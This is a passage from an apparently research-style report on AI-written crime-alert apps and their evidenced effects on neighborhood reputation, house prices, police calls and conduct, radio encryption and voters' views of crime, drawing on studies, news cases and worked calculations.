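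A buyer might trust the seller and still not want to carry cash to an unfamiliar area. Besbris and other researchers later reversed the roles and answered phone ads as buyers, signaling the buyer's race or ethnicity as well as neighborhood. Sellers again favored people from affluent areas, according to Rice University's *Sellers on classified ad websites favor buyers from affluent neighborhoods* (2019). This suggests that the address affected how people judged the other person, and not only whether they were willing to travel there. But disadvantaged neighborhoods differ from affluent ones in poverty as well as crime, so neither experiment isolates the effect of a reputation for crime.

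The closest evidence on the effects of publicly labeling a neighborhood dangerous comes from Sweden. In December 2015, the national police unexpectedly released an internal list, with maps, of 55 "troubled neighborhoods," which newspapers called "no-go" zones. Domínguez, Grönqvist and Santavirta (2025), in *Effects of Neighborhood Labeling on Student Performance and Sorting*, compared how outcomes changed for teenagers in listed and unlisted neighborhoods. Any sudden change was probably due to the label, because the police had chosen the neighborhoods for long-standing problems and the release brought no immediate increase in police staffing or school funding.

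News coverage of the listed places became more negative. Students' grades did not change significantly, but students enrolled in high schools that were about 6.4 percent farther from home and slightly worse, by 0.043 standard deviations of school quality. A student who would otherwise have attended a school at the 50th percentile nationally would attend one at about the 48th. Domínguez and colleagues estimate that this drop in school quality would reduce earnings at age 28 by about a third of one percent. The drop was larger for students from better-off families.

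These effects are small, but they followed from broadly correct information, since the listed neighborhoods did have serious problems. The list added publicity and a sharp line between the places on it and those that narrowly missed it. An alert map has no such line, and one alert carries less authority than a police report, so a single alert would probably have much less effect, though thousands over several years might have more. Domínguez and colleagues also found no evidence that families moved away, which is a reason to doubt that alerts would quickly empty a neighborhood.

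### House prices and the cost of error

When house prices fall after people learn about crime, some of the fall may correct a price that was too high because buyers had underestimated the danger. The fall therefore does not show that they overreacted. Suppose buyers on a hypothetical street will pay $2,000 less for each additional burglary a year per 1,000 homes. The true rate is 10, but buyers think it is 5 before they receive alerts and 25 after a year of them.

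| Rate that buyers believe | Price of a typical house |
|---|---|
| 5, before the alerts | $290,000 |
| 10, the true rate | $280,000 |
| 25, after the alerts | $250,000 |

The price falls by $40,000. Of this, $10,000 is a correction, because informed buyers would never have paid it. The other $30,000 is a penalty for a mistake. In general, if *k* is the discount for each additional burglary, *b*₀ and *b*₁ are the rates buyers believe before and after the alerts, and *t* is the true rate, then

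$$\text{fall in price} = k(b_1 - b_0) = \underbrace{k(t - b_0)}_{\text{correction}} + \underbrace{k(b_1 - t)}_{\text{penalty}}$$

Sales records reveal only the total. To divide it, a researcher would also need to know the true rate and what buyers believed.

The best-known studies of published crime information and house prices concern American sex-offender registries, which list convicted people's home addresses. *Estimates of the Impact of Crime Risk on Property Values from Megan's Laws* (Linden and Rockoff, 2008) found that homes in one North Carolina county lost about 4 percent of their value after an offender moved in within a tenth of a mile. *Fear of Crime and Housing Prices* (Pope, 2008) found that prices near an offender in a Florida county fell by 2.3 percent and recovered once the offender left. The recovery suggests that buyers were reacting to the current listing and that the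 stigma did not last.

Linden and Rockoff also tried to work out whether a fall of that size was reasonable. If buyers had judged the added risk correctly, the lower prices implied that they valued avoiding one sexual offense at more than $1 million, far above the usual estimates of the cost to victims. Buyers may have cared that much, but the researchers could not rule out that buyers overestimated the risk or disliked living near an offender whatever the risk.

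The effect of alerts on prices is hard to predict because alerts differ from a registry. A registry gives buyers a lasting fact about one house, while an alert describes an event that may be over within the hour. A buyer who checks CrimeRadar before making an offer has to use two weeks of incidents to guess what the next ten years will be like.

Radio encryption could provide a better test. When a police department encrypts its channels, scanner apps suddenly lose their source, but local crime doesn't necessarily change. Researchers could compare house prices and shop visits there with those in similar towns that kept their police radio open. They would have to rule out that the department encrypted its radio because crime was already rising.

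### Why property sites dropped crime maps

In December 2021, Realtor.com removed the crime map from its search results. Its chief executive, David Doctorow, said the industry had rated neighborhoods with measures that "unfairly penalize communities of color," according to The Real Deal's *Realtor.com nixes crime map in effort to promote fair housing* (2021). Trulia, which Zillow owns, planned to drop its crime data in 2022, according to a news report listed in *Does Crime Data Have Any Place on Real Estate Sites?* Redfin had no crime data and had decided not to add any, though some headlines said it had removed its data too.

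Redfin's chief growth officer, Christian Taubman, gave the most detailed reasons for leaving crime data off listings. The National Association of Realtors' *Realtor.com, Redfin Remove Crime Data on Listings* reports his argument that the FBI's figures miss most crimes, so the recorded ones may give a skewed picture, and that some reported crimes may not have been crimes at all, since most go unsolved. He also considered victimization surveys, but Fox Business' *Real estate websites don't include crime data from property listings* quotes the company's concern that any racial bias in people's answers would carry over into the data. Taubman thought the risk of reinforcing bias was too great, given the country's history of housing discrimination.

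Crimes missing from the data can distort a crime map, although the error could go either way. If people in one district distrust the police and report fewer burglaries, the map will make that district look safer than it is. Unsolved crimes are a weaker reason to doubt the map, because the homes were still burgled even though police never catch most burglars.

The case for keeping the data is that buyers are making one of the largest purchases of their lives and have good reason to care about crime. The Post Millennial's *Realty sites remove neighborhood crime data from property descriptions*, an article in a conservative outlet, adds that the law already forbids lenders and agents to discriminate. Those laws don't stop a buyer from misreading a map, so they do little to address Taubman's concern. The first argument is stronger, because buyers will still care about crime after the figures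 are removed. Without a crime rate, they may judge a neighborhood by the race of the people on the street, which is the shortcut that worries the critics. Or they may replace an imperfect rate with an alert app that lists incidents without any rate. Showing recorded crime per resident beside the city average, with a plain warning about unreported offenses, would probably mislead buyers less than either of these.

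### Profiling on neighborhood platforms

On apps that publish residents' posts, race can affect who gets reported as well as how readers judge a place. In the East Bay Express article *Racial Profiling Via Nextdoor.com*, Levin (2015) described White residents of Oakland, California, posting warnings about Black people walking down a street, driving or knocking on a door. Some of those people were neighbors. For Motherboard's *Amazon's Home Security Company Is Turning Everyone Into Cops*, Haskins (2019) reviewed more than 100 posts on the Neighbors app, made over about two months near the outlet's Brooklyn office. Most of the people whom users called suspicious were people of color.

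Haskins's count has no comparison group, so it can't show profiling without the racial makeup of everyone who walked past those doorbells, or the share of suspicious-person posts that described something a crime victim would recognize. The Oakland cases are individually stronger evidence because the posts described ordinary behavior. They also fit older experiments, cited by Quillian and Pager, in which people watched Black and White figures do the same thing and usually judged the Black figure more threatening.

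All of this evidence concerns posts that people wrote. Scanner apps don't ask users whom they find suspicious, but their alerts can still repeat profiling by 911 callers. If a caller reports a Black teenager looking into cars and the dispatcher repeats it, an accurate AI summary will pass on the caller's suspicion in the neutral style of a news item. A reader of a Nextdoor post can at least see that a neighbor wrote it, and may know that this neighbor often reports people.

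### When an alert marks a person

One false alert among 440 in a year should barely change a neighborhood's reputation, but a person may appear in only one alert, and if that alert is false, it can be all that strangers know about them.

In 2021, before AI wrote alerts, Citizen offered a $30,000 reward for information leading to the arrest of whoever had started a Los Angeles wildfire. The company's chief executive had pushed for the reward. Citizen then named an innocent man as the arsonist on its livestream and sent notifications to more than 800,000 users, according to Law Officer's *The Citizen crime app frames an innocent man*. People made this mistake while deliberately searching for the arsonist.

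On May 28, 2026, a man walking his dog in Park Rapids, Minnesota, found his cousin's eight-year-old stepson in the water at a park. By his account, he shouted, "Don't make me put hands on you," to get the boy to come out. He says CrimeRadar then labeled the resulting dispatch, a routine "officer assist," as a sex crime, according to Ground News' *Minnesota man accuses AI crime app of defamation* (2026), a summary of local newspaper reports. Police filed no charges, according to Ground News' *Case involving Park Rapids man shows dangers of AI crime apps* (2026).

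An alert can identify someone without naming them. In a small town, anyone who was there may recognize the person from a time, a park and a police visit, and can tell others. The man said he had become afraid to walk his dog down the street. The alert stayed online for two weeks, CrimeRadar's usual limit, so it may have expired without anyone correcting it.

He complained to the consumer protection division of the Minnesota attorney general's office and demanded that Scoopz, the company behind CrimeRadar, take the alert down within 72 hours. In June he was still struggling to find a lawyer and was using the AI model Claude to build his case. The claim that he sued is unconfirmed. *Crime Radar Pulse*, an automated news digest, says he filed a defamation suit, but another item from the same digest, Wu's *CrimeRadar Hit with Legal Threat Over False Sex Crime Label*, says only that he planned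 legal action. Neither names a court or case number, and the newspaper summaries mention only the complaint and the demand.

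## Effects on calls to the police and on police conduct

Alerts may lead residents to call the police to ask whether a report is true, or to report more of what they find suspicious. They may also change what officers do. Police have described getting calls from people checking AI-written alerts, but nobody has published a count. No study has tested whether alerts make residents report more. The best measurements of police conduct come from studies of gunshot sensors, which alert officers instead of the public.

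### Calls to check an alert

In the fall of 2025, Nextdoor sent residents of Boulder, Colorado, a false alert about an active shooter at a federal facility. Nextdoor uses an AI service called Samdesk to generate such alerts, and the AI had taken its information from an old online post, according to a police spokesperson cited in Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO*. Someone shared a screenshot on Reddit, and dispatchers got "several calls" from worried residents while police rushed to find out what was happening. Residents had good reason to take the alert seriously, because Boulder had experienced a mass shooting at a supermarket in 2021 and an attack on Pearl Street only months before the alert.

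Nextdoor says it removes posts that prove inaccurate. The spokesperson objected that removing a post doesn't tell anyone whether something happened. A resident who saw the alert and can no longer find it may have more reason to call the police.

CrimeRadar's disclaimer, which advises users to verify alerts with official sources, could also produce calls to the police. Late at night, the easiest official source to reach is probably a police dispatcher. Greenfield's dispatch supervisor, Cindy Hunter, told the Athol Daily News that residents who call to fact-check the app can "tie-up" dispatchers when other people need emergency help. Dispatchers can't disclose certain details, so the caller may not get an answer. But Greenfield's police chief said his department had not had a problem with such calls.

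People sometimes learn that an alert is false without calling anyone. On January 30, 2026, an AI app alerted people in Frederick, Colorado, to a "commercial blaze" downtown when firefighters were only running an exercise. According to Firehouse, a Facebook commenter soon replied from inside the building that nothing was going on. In Orange, the neighboring police department asked about a shooter at Town Hall.

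Real emergencies also prompt unnecessary calls. During a fire in July 2025, Boulder officials asked people to keep 911 lines open by not calling in further reports, according to the City of Boulder's *Stay informed with the latest public safety updates*. To judge the burden of false alerts, we would therefore want to compare the calls they prompt with those that follow any visible fire.

"Several" is the only figure for Boulder, and no dispatch center seems to have published how many calls followed an app's alert. Even a modest number could matter in a small center. Suppose a false alert reaches 20,000 phones in a county, 1 person in 1,000 calls within ten minutes, and each call takes two minutes. Two call-takers are on duty. The ratio of work arriving to work they can do is

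$$\frac{Nqt}{cT} = \frac{20{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 2}{2 \times 10} = 2$$

where *N* is the number of phones, *q* is the share of people who call, *t* is the length of a call in minutes, *c* is the number of call-takers and *T* is the period in minutes over which the calls arrive. Anything above 1 means that callers have to wait. In this case, the call-takers would need another ten minutes to clear the backlog, and someone reporting a heart attack could be stuck in it unless the center answers emergency lines first. A city center with 20 call-takers would have a ratio of 0.2 and would barely notice.

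Dispatch centers record the time of every call, so the effect of false alerts on calls to the police would be easy to study. Researchers could compare the calls made in the half hour after a false alert with those made in the same half hour in other weeks.

### Whether alerts make residents report more

Alerts might worry residents into calling the police about strangers they would once have ignored, or they might lead residents to call less often because they assume the police already know about anything on the app. Researchers would have to assign alerts at random and count people's calls to find out which happens more, and nobody appears to have done so.

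Some causal evidence suggests that information can change whom people want to call. In a survey experiment, Ba, Baskar and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Demand for Police Alternatives*, introduced Americans to dontcallthepolice.com, a directory of emergency services outside government. People who learned about the directory relied significantly less on the police for nonviolent situations. Their answers about violent situations did not change, which makes sense because the police have no substitute there. In a follow-up survey, the same people were more likely to remember 988, the national suicide hotline, as an alternative.

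The experiment suggests that demand for police depends partly on whether people know of anyone else to call, as well as on how much trouble they see. An app that presents every disturbance as a police matter could conceivably raise that demand. But Ba and colleagues tested a directory, not crime alerts, and finding that some information lowers demand does not establish that different information would raise it. They also measured survey answers rather than actual calls, and someone who chooses a crisis line on a questionnaire may still dial 911 when a man is shouting outside her window.

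A separate field experiment and interviews found that police resisted the directory, even though the public supported alternatives for nonviolent situations. Departments may therefore be reluctant to promote the directory even if they complain about unnecessary calls, which it could help reduce.

Research on gunshot sensors gives some reason to expect that automated alerts reduce calls to the police. After St. Louis installed ShotSpotter, 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30 percent, according to a study cited in the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Residents may have decided that the sensors made calling unnecessary. If app users reason the same way, the police could lose useful information that callers can provide, such as whether someone is bleeding or what car drove off.

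In Pittsburgh, 911 calls fell by half after ShotSpotter sensors were installed. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, concludes in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the sensors alone now alert police to half the gunfire that used to prompt calls. That conclusion assumes the amount of gunfire stayed the same, but a drop in shootings would also reduce calls.

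Residents report little of the gunfire that occurs. The Chicago inspector cites research from Washington, D.C., in which 12.4 percent of gunfire incidents led to a 911 call. However, the researchers used ShotSpotter detections as their count of gunfire. If half of those detections had been fireworks or other noises, and every call had concerned real shots, residents would have reported about 25 percent of the actual gunfire.

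### Gunshot alerts and police stops

ShotSpotter's microphones pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from, and a company employee listens to the recording before alerting the police. Unlike CrimeRadar notifications, these alerts go to officers and have human review. They are still the closest measured case, because police record what they find after responding.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined every alert that sent Chicago officers to a scene between January 2020 and May 2021.

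| What police records show | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Officers responded | 50,176 | 100% |
| Officers reported an outcome | 41,830 | 83.4% |
| Officers found evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Officers documented at least one stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| Officers patted someone down in such a stop | 825 | 1.6% |
| Officers recovered a gun in such a stop | 152 | 0.3% |

Officers found evidence of a gun crime in 10.9 percent of the alerts with a reported outcome, so they usually had nothing to act on at the scene. The other alerts were not necessarily false, since a shooter may leave before the police arrive and shell casings are easy to miss in the dark. SoundThinking has advertised 97 percent accuracy, but Topper and Ferrazares noted in their 2024 draft of *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* that nobody has independently tested that figure. Both numbers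 could be correct, because the company's measures whether a gun was fired and the inspector's measures whether officers found evidence.

The table also omits some stops because officers didn't always record the alert's number. The inspector's staff searched other reports for the system's name, found it in 1,366, and read a sample of 72. In 10 of these, officers who were not responding to a particular alert cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it.

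In one of the 10 cases, officers on patrol noticed a car parked more than 12 inches from the curb. They shone a spotlight on it and saw the passenger reach toward his waist. An officer patted the passenger down, found no weapon and gave him a warning after finding an open bottle of cognac. The report began by describing the area as one with many ShotSpotter notifications. Only one of the 10 stops led to an arrest, of a man who ran and dropped a loaded gun.

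American law gives officers a reason to record how many alerts an area receives. The Supreme Court has held that being in a high-crime area does not by itself justify a stop, but can count alongside other grounds for suspicion. A high number of alerts can therefore help an officer justify a stop when the other grounds are weak, such as a badly parked car and a nervous passenger.

A high number of alerts is much stronger evidence about an area than about any person in it. Suppose an area has 5,000 residents and 100 alerts a year, all of them real gunshots, each fired by a different resident. Then 2 percent of the residents fired a gun that year. The other 98 percent would still live in an area "known for" its alerts, and an officer could not use the number of alerts to tell them from the residents who fired.

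Better microphones wouldn't stop automated alerts from changing how officers behave. Joh (2022), in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, points out that critics and defenders of police technology tend to focus on the machine's errors, but in Chicago automation also changed officers' behavior.

The inspector's evidence for that change is suggestive but limited. The sample took one report from each of 12 police districts in each of six quarters, so the 10 in 72 figure doesn't estimate the rate for all Chicago stops. Some officers might also have made the same stops without ShotSpotter and cited gang activity instead. We can't tell from a written report whether the alerts prompted the stop or only helped to justify it afterward.

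Research by the criminologist Eric Piza in Chicago and Kansas City found no increase in police enforcement after ShotSpotter alerts compared with 911 calls, according to the National Institute of Justice. This is evidence against the claim that officers act more aggressively after a sensor alert than after a phone call. It doesn't settle whether alerts affect how officers behave on ordinary patrols, when they are responding to neither.

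### Time taken from other calls

Responding to alerts also takes time. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, found that after a Chicago police district began using ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 22 percent longer to send officers to 911 calls unrelated to gunfire. Officers took 13 percent longer to arrive, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9 percent.

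Chicago introduced the sensors in 12 of its 22 districts at different times between January 2017 and May 2018, so the researchers could compare changes in response times in districts that had just received the sensors with changes elsewhere. In their 2024 draft, they estimated that the most urgent calls were delayed by about one minute before dispatch and two minutes in total. ShotSpotter generated about 70 dispatches a day, and each took around 20 minutes once officers arrived. Three or more officers attended on average, so the dispatches took up about 75 hours of police time a day.

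The delays were larger on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as we would expect if the alerts were using up police time. About 45 percent of the records lacked an arrival time, but the dispatch times were complete, so the evidence is firmer for the delay in dispatch than for the further delay in arrival.

A Detroit study by Davis et al. found that ShotSpotter increased gunshot-related calls for service by 322 percent but did not significantly change police travel time. This may be consistent with the Chicago result, because travel time is normally measured from when an officer sets off and so would exclude the wait for an officer to become free.

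Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that response times for the most urgent calls, excluding gunshots, then improved by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that had lost sensors, about twice the improvement in areas that never had them.

SoundThinking replied that the project had compared summer with winter, when crime is lower, and had left out the gunshot calls that the sensors were meant to help with. It also said that the two sets of areas were too different to compare, and that a proper year-on-year comparison would have shown almost no effect. The criticism of the 4.2-minute figure is valid, but the project's website also compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which removes most of the seasonal problem. In that comparison, response times fell by 2.36 minutes in the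 former sensor areas and 1.10 minutes elsewhere, a difference of about 1.25 minutes.

Even that difference may be due to an 11.3 percent fall in violent crime in the former sensor areas over the same period, which could have freed up officers by itself. The shutdown result is more persuasive alongside the study by Topper and Ferrazares, since responses slowed when the sensors arrived and sped up after they were removed.

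SoundThinking's main defense is that the sensors get help to gunshot victims sooner. It cites Piza's finding that alerts in Kansas City came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. It also cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate, published as a newspaper op-ed, that there was about a 3-in-4 chance that the sensors saved around 85 lives a year in Chicago. Undark's *In Some Cities, Second Thoughts About Gunshot Detection Sensors* (2024) describes a 2024 analysis that found no effect on fatal or nonfatal shootings in Chicago, so the number of lives saved is still disputed. The faster response to gunfire is better established, but a department with a fixed number of officers may be responding more slowly to other calls as a result.

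These percentages don't apply to phone apps. A ShotSpotter alert in Chicago sends officers out automatically, whereas a Citizen or CrimeRadar alert takes up police time only if somebody calls about it or an officer decides to check. In a city with plenty of free officers, alerts could take almost no police time away from other work.

### New York's partnership with Citizen

Under a 2025 agreement with Citizen, New York City opened an official account on the app and gave its police, fire and emergency management departments access to a dashboard for viewing and downloading videos that users had submitted from incident scenes. The Mayor's Office said the footage could help with investigations and reviews, and that the arrangement cost the city nothing.

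New York City's official Citizen account lets officials send notifications to a particular neighborhood, ZIP code or borough. The city's own alert service, Notify NYC, had 1.2 million subscribers, well under half the number the city gave for Citizen. Officials used the new account within days, during a mass shooting on Park Avenue. A mayoral spokesperson told the Amsterdam News that it let the administration publish updates as events unfolded (*Concerned citizen city partners with crime alert app*, 2025). In a case like Boulder's, officials could use such an account to tell everyone who received a false alert that there was no shooter, which might prevent some of the calls to the police.

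The video dashboard drew more criticism. S.T.O.P. (2025), a New York privacy and civil rights group, condemned the partnership as crowdsourced surveillance and warned that apps like Citizen promote racial profiling and facilitate police violence. Roth (2025) reports in *Citizen will share crime videos with the NYPD* that users can opt out of sharing videos directly with agencies, but anyone can still view and download whatever they post. The opt-out therefore offers little protection against a determined officer. Its main practical effect is to make officers search the app, which is less convenient than using the dashboard.

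Citizen already gave police information in response to warrants and had a faster procedure for emergencies, so the partnership extended an existing relationship. No published evaluation shows how often New York's police have used the videos or whether the videos have changed whom officers stop. The group's warning about profiling is reasonable, but there is no direct evidence for it from this program yet.

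### Radio encryption and scanner apps

Police can also respond to the apps by taking their radio traffic off public channels. After a drill in Frederick led to a false alert about a fire, the local fire district said it would move such drills to a channel that doesn't air publicly. That seems sensible, since the public loses little by missing a drill, but encrypting a police department's everyday channels is a much bigger step.

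Some departments name the apps when they explain why they encrypt their radio traffic. Police in Fremont, California, warned in *Radio Encryption* that anyone with a smartphone scanning app could note down details or turn up and disrupt an active incident. Hooke and Ferreira's *Police Radio Encryption* (2026), from Fairfax County, Virginia, observed that listening to police radio once took special equipment and knowledge. Police chiefs around Cincinnati were discussing encryption in spring 2026, and Hoodline's *Cincy cops eye going dark as scanner feeds face countywide blackout* (2026) notes that it would disrupt both Citizen and CrimeRadar there.

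But encryption has spread mainly for reasons other than AI alerts. Minnesota's Hennepin County Sheriff's Office encrypted its radio in 2019, before the AI scanner apps became popular. Sedgwick County (2026), which includes Wichita, Kansas, cited FBI rules on protecting criminal justice information when it encrypted its police channels in April 2026. New York's police cited officer safety and the privacy of victims and witnesses, according to Police1.

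The privacy argument for encrypting police radio is strong because dispatchers read out names, addresses and medical details, and an app can now turn them into text that anyone can search. The argument against encryption is that open radio lets people learn about police activity without waiting for the police to announce it. The public has been able to hear American police calls since 1933, when Bayonne, New Jersey, installed a two-way system, according to Kansas Press Association's *The distance between the police and public is literally widening* (2026). Its writer, a veteran reporter, says journalists knew that radio traffic could be wrong and treated it as a reason to start asking questions. AI scanner apps often publish reports before anyone has checked them, leaving readers to do so.

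The loss is clearest during a major emergency. When a gunman attacked Annunciation Church in Minneapolis in August 2025, encryption limited what outsiders could hear. The founder of MN Crime Watch, a popular social media page, said scanner traffic gave only "limited, fragmented details" (Star Tribune, *More Twin Cities law enforcement locking down police radio traffic, stirring debate*). Scanner enthusiasts in Johnson County, Kansas, predicted to KCUR (2024) that rumors would fill the gap, and pointed to the incorrect information already on Nextdoor. Their prediction is plausible, but nobody has compared the number of false posts before and after a department encrypted its radio.

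Police in Boulder reject the idea that radio encryption makes them less accountable. According to the City of Boulder, a department leader said that every transmission is still recorded, and that they had never seen a scanner app uncover misconduct in 27 years of policing. However, the recordings are useful only if outsiders can get them, and a reporter who hears about an incident a week later can't interview witnesses at the scene.

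Encrypting police radio would not stop all false alerts. Boulder's active-shooter alert came from an old online post, so it could have gone out even if the police radio had been fully encrypted. In Longmont, where fire radio is still open, CrimeRadar reported an apartment fire that the city knew nothing about.

Some places have tried to protect private details without encrypting all police radio. The Seattle Police Department planned to keep its main dispatch channels open in 2026 while encrypting more of its tactical traffic, which would leave scanner apps with most of their usual material. New York has chosen narrower access. In December 2025, the governor vetoed a bill that would have given credentialed journalists access to encrypted police radio statewide, according to West Side Spirit's *Hochul Vetoes Bill to Keep Police Radios Unencrypted; Press Cries Foul!* (2025). The New York City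 Council passed its own measure that month, and it became law in 2026 after Mayor Mamdani declined to veto it.

New York City law requires police to broadcast critical incidents in real time on a citywide channel open to the public, according to the New York State Broadcasters Association's *NYC Police Encryption Legislation Becomes Law*. Journalists, but not the public, also get access to precinct channels and others that don't routinely carry sensitive information. An app limited to the public channel would pick up the city's worst emergencies but miss routine calls. Its alerts might contain fewer trivial incidents and private details, but they would give users an even more selective picture of New York.

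## Effects on political attitudes and votes

Alerts could affect politics by raising perceived crime, which would make crime a more important political issue and lead voters to favor tougher policies or punish incumbents. Studies of television and newspapers support some of these steps. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether alert apps change votes, and none of the evidence below concerns AI-written alerts.

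Each step loses people. Suppose a city has 200,000 voters, and 10 percent of them use an alert app. The alerts persuade a tenth of those users that crime is higher than they had thought, a fifth of the persuaded make crime their main issue, and half of those switch candidates. The number of switched votes is

$$200{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 = 200$$

If all 200 voters switched from one leading candidate to the other, the margin would change by 400 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. In this invented case, the alerts affect votes as critics of the apps would expect, but the effect could decide only a very close race.

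### National and local perceptions

In October 2025, 49 percent of Americans called crime in the country extremely or very serious, while 12 percent said the same of crime in their own area, according to Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025). The gap has averaged 43 points since 2000. Both ratings have improved since 2023, and reported fear has also fallen.

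| Share of US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call US crime extremely or very serious | 63% | 56% | 49% |
| Call local crime extremely or very serious | 17% | 14% | 12% |
| Would be afraid to walk alone at night somewhere within a mile of home | 40% | 35% | 31% |

By November 2026, 46 percent of Americans thought that crime in the country had risen over the past year, the lowest share since 2001. Asher (2026) reports in *Americans' Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* that murder and every type of violent and property crime fell in 2025 and appear to have kept falling in 2026. Public perception has become more accurate, but nearly half the country is still wrong about the direction of the trend.

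Much of the change came from party loyalty. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans who said crime was rising fell from 90 to 35 percent, while among Democrats it rose from 29 to 45 percent.

People can be right to rate crime as a worse problem nationally than locally. If most serious crime happens in a tenth of the country's neighborhoods, people in the other nine-tenths can correctly say that their own area is fine and that the country has a serious problem.

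In *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions*, Gallup senior scientist Frank Newport gives the usual explanation for the gap between perceptions of local and national crime, which is that people know local crime from experience and national crime from the news. National news explains the gap better than local alerts do. The gap existed in 2000, sixteen years before Citizen's first version, and similar gaps exist for schools, health care and the economy. Alerts should also narrow the gap rather than widen it, because they bring bad news about the reader's own area.

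Ratings of local crime improved while the AI scanner apps were spreading, so a large national effect is unlikely, but polls could easily miss a smaller one. If 5 percent of adults used an alert app and it led a fifth of them to call local crime very serious, the national figure would rise by one point, which is well within a poll's sampling error. The apps could also make some users less worried about crime. CrimeRadar's spokesperson told the Athol Daily News that users often say the app gives them peace of mind.

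Newport adds that party differences almost disappear when the question is local. In 2025, 65 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats called national crime serious, but only 11 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats said so of their own area. However, The Marshall Project (2025) found in 25 years of Gallup surveys that people were less afraid to walk at night, and thought local crime was lower, when their party held the White House. Party may have little effect on whether people call local crime serious, but some effect on how safe they feel. A study of alerts that ignored party could mistake the effect of a change of president for an effect of the app.

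### From perceived crime to political importance

Believing that crime is serious doesn't make it the issue people vote on. In 2023, Gallup found that a record 63 percent of respondents called national crime serious, but only 3 percent named it as the country's most important problem. *What Midterm Voters Said About Crime* (Asher, 2026) reports a similar result for the 2026 midterm elections, when about 3 percent of voters in a survey of 113,000 people by the research organization NORC said crime was the most important issue.

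Crime looks far more important in other polls. In August 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Two Parties Even on Crime Issue* found that most voters expected crime to be an important issue in the midterms. Both results can be true because a voter can call several issues important but rank only one first. The 3 percent figure better indicates how many votes crime might decide by itself, though a second or third concern can still sway an undecided voter.

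The NORC survey also found that very few people saw crime as a major problem in their own community, while most saw it as one in big cities. More voters called crime a major local problem in states with more property crime, so these local judgments had some basis in fact. Republicans' views of big cities barely varied with the crime rate in their own state.

Alerts are more likely to matter in a race for mayor, sheriff or district attorney than in a national election, because they concern the area those officials are responsible for. In national races, voters draw on beliefs about places most of them never visit, and an alert about a robbery two streets away gives them little information about those places.

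Worry about crime can also be part of a wider discontent. A 2026 report by Lopez and Graham for the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, used decades of Gallup data to look for influences on this worry other than crime itself. Personal experiences and economic conditions mattered as much as crime, according to News From The States' *Americans' views on crime often diverge from actual crime trends, report says* (2026). Voters who worry about crime and turn against the mayor may therefore be reacting to economic problems such as high rent.

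### When Italian viewers saw less crime news

The best evidence that crime news changes political priorities comes from a natural experiment in Italy, which replaced analogue television with digital region by region between 2008 and 2012. Within days of each switch, the number of free national channels rose from about 7 to more than 50. The six main channels broadcast about twice as many crime stories as an independent rival, and their combined audience share fell from 82 to 60 percent.

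Mastrorocco and Minale (*News Media and Crime Perceptions*, 2018) compared regions that had switched with regions still waiting. The switch dates had no apparent connection to local opinion, so the comparison largely avoids the problem that worried people may choose to watch more crime news. Among people aged 50 and over, the chance of naming crime as one of the country's three main problems fell by about 8.3 percent, which would be a drop from 60 in 100 people to about 55. The effect appeared within months and kept growing. Younger people, who watched less television and used other media more, accounted for little of it.

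This finding covers the first two steps of the chain together because the question was about priorities. There is also some evidence for the last step, since local spending on police fell after the switch and the center-right coalition lost votes in the 2010 elections.

The lost votes are harder to attribute to changed views of crime. Silvio Berlusconi, the center-right leader and then prime minister, owned three of the six channels and could influence two more, so viewers who left those channels saw less favorable coverage of him as well as less crime news. Mastrorocco and Minale did not try to measure how much of the loss came from changed views of crime.

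With less crime news, Berlusconi's governing coalition lost votes, perhaps because Italian voters associated it with being tough on crime. More crime news may therefore help the party that voters trust on crime, whether or not it is in office. In the United States in 2026, it was not obvious which party that would be, since Rasmussen Reports found the two about even.

### Crime coverage and the Swiss minaret vote

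In November 2009, Swiss voters unexpectedly approved a ban on building minarets. The far-right Swiss People's Party had campaigned for it by linking Islam with violence. *Anti-Muslim Voting and Media Coverage of Immigrant Crimes* (Couttenier, Hatte and colleagues, 2021) tests whether newspaper coverage of crimes by immigrants increased support for the ban.

They first matched articles in 12 newspapers to police records of homicides and attempted homicides. In 2009 and 2010, 85 of the 235 foreign suspects (36 percent) appeared in at least one paper, compared with 53 of the 272 Swiss suspects (19 percent). This gap in coverage was largest in the three months before the vote. Police recorded 6.9 such crimes per 100,000 immigrants and 2.2 per 100,000 Swiss, but covering 36 percent of foreign suspects and 19 percent of Swiss ones would make that threefold difference look almost sixfold.

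People hostile to immigrants may prefer newspapers that cover immigrant crime, so a simple comparison of towns would be misleading. The researchers instead used differences in coverage that arose from the location of newsrooms. Papers were more likely to report a crime that happened near their own offices. If a foreigner killed someone near one paper's newsroom, that paper's readers in distant towns would see more about it than their neighbors who read another paper. These differences are close to random and unrelated to readers' attitudes.

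Towns more exposed to news of immigrant crime voted more heavily for the ban. Couttenier and colleagues estimate that without the bias in coverage, support would have been 53.5 percent instead of 57.6 percent. That is a large effect for news coverage, but the ban would still have passed.

The estimate doesn't apply to all crime news, because the coverage identified offenders' nationality and voters were deciding on a measure aimed at a minority that the campaign had already linked to violence. Couttenier and colleagues cite a study in Germany by Keita and colleagues, which found that concern about immigration fell when news reports disclosed more often that offenders were native Germans. The suspect's identity can evidently matter as much as the amount of crime people read about.

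### Crime news and support for punishment

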